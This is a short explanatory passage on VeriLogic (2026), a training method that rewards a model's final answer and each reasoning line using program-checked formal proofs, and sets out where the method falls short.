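A program, rather than a trained grader, can check reasoning steps written as formal proofs. *VeriLogic* (2026) rewards a model separately for its final answer and for each line of reasoning. The reward for each line depends on whether its conclusion matches the correct label, whether a program accepts its proof, and whether the reasoning, proof and final answer agree. A correct answer with an invalid proof therefore cannot earn full reward. Some statements can be neither proved nor disproved from the given facts, so the correct answer is "unknown". The method gives no proof reward for that answer, because failing to find a proof does not show that none exists. It also does not independently check every step written in ordinary language, so a valid proof can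 still accompany a faulty explanation.
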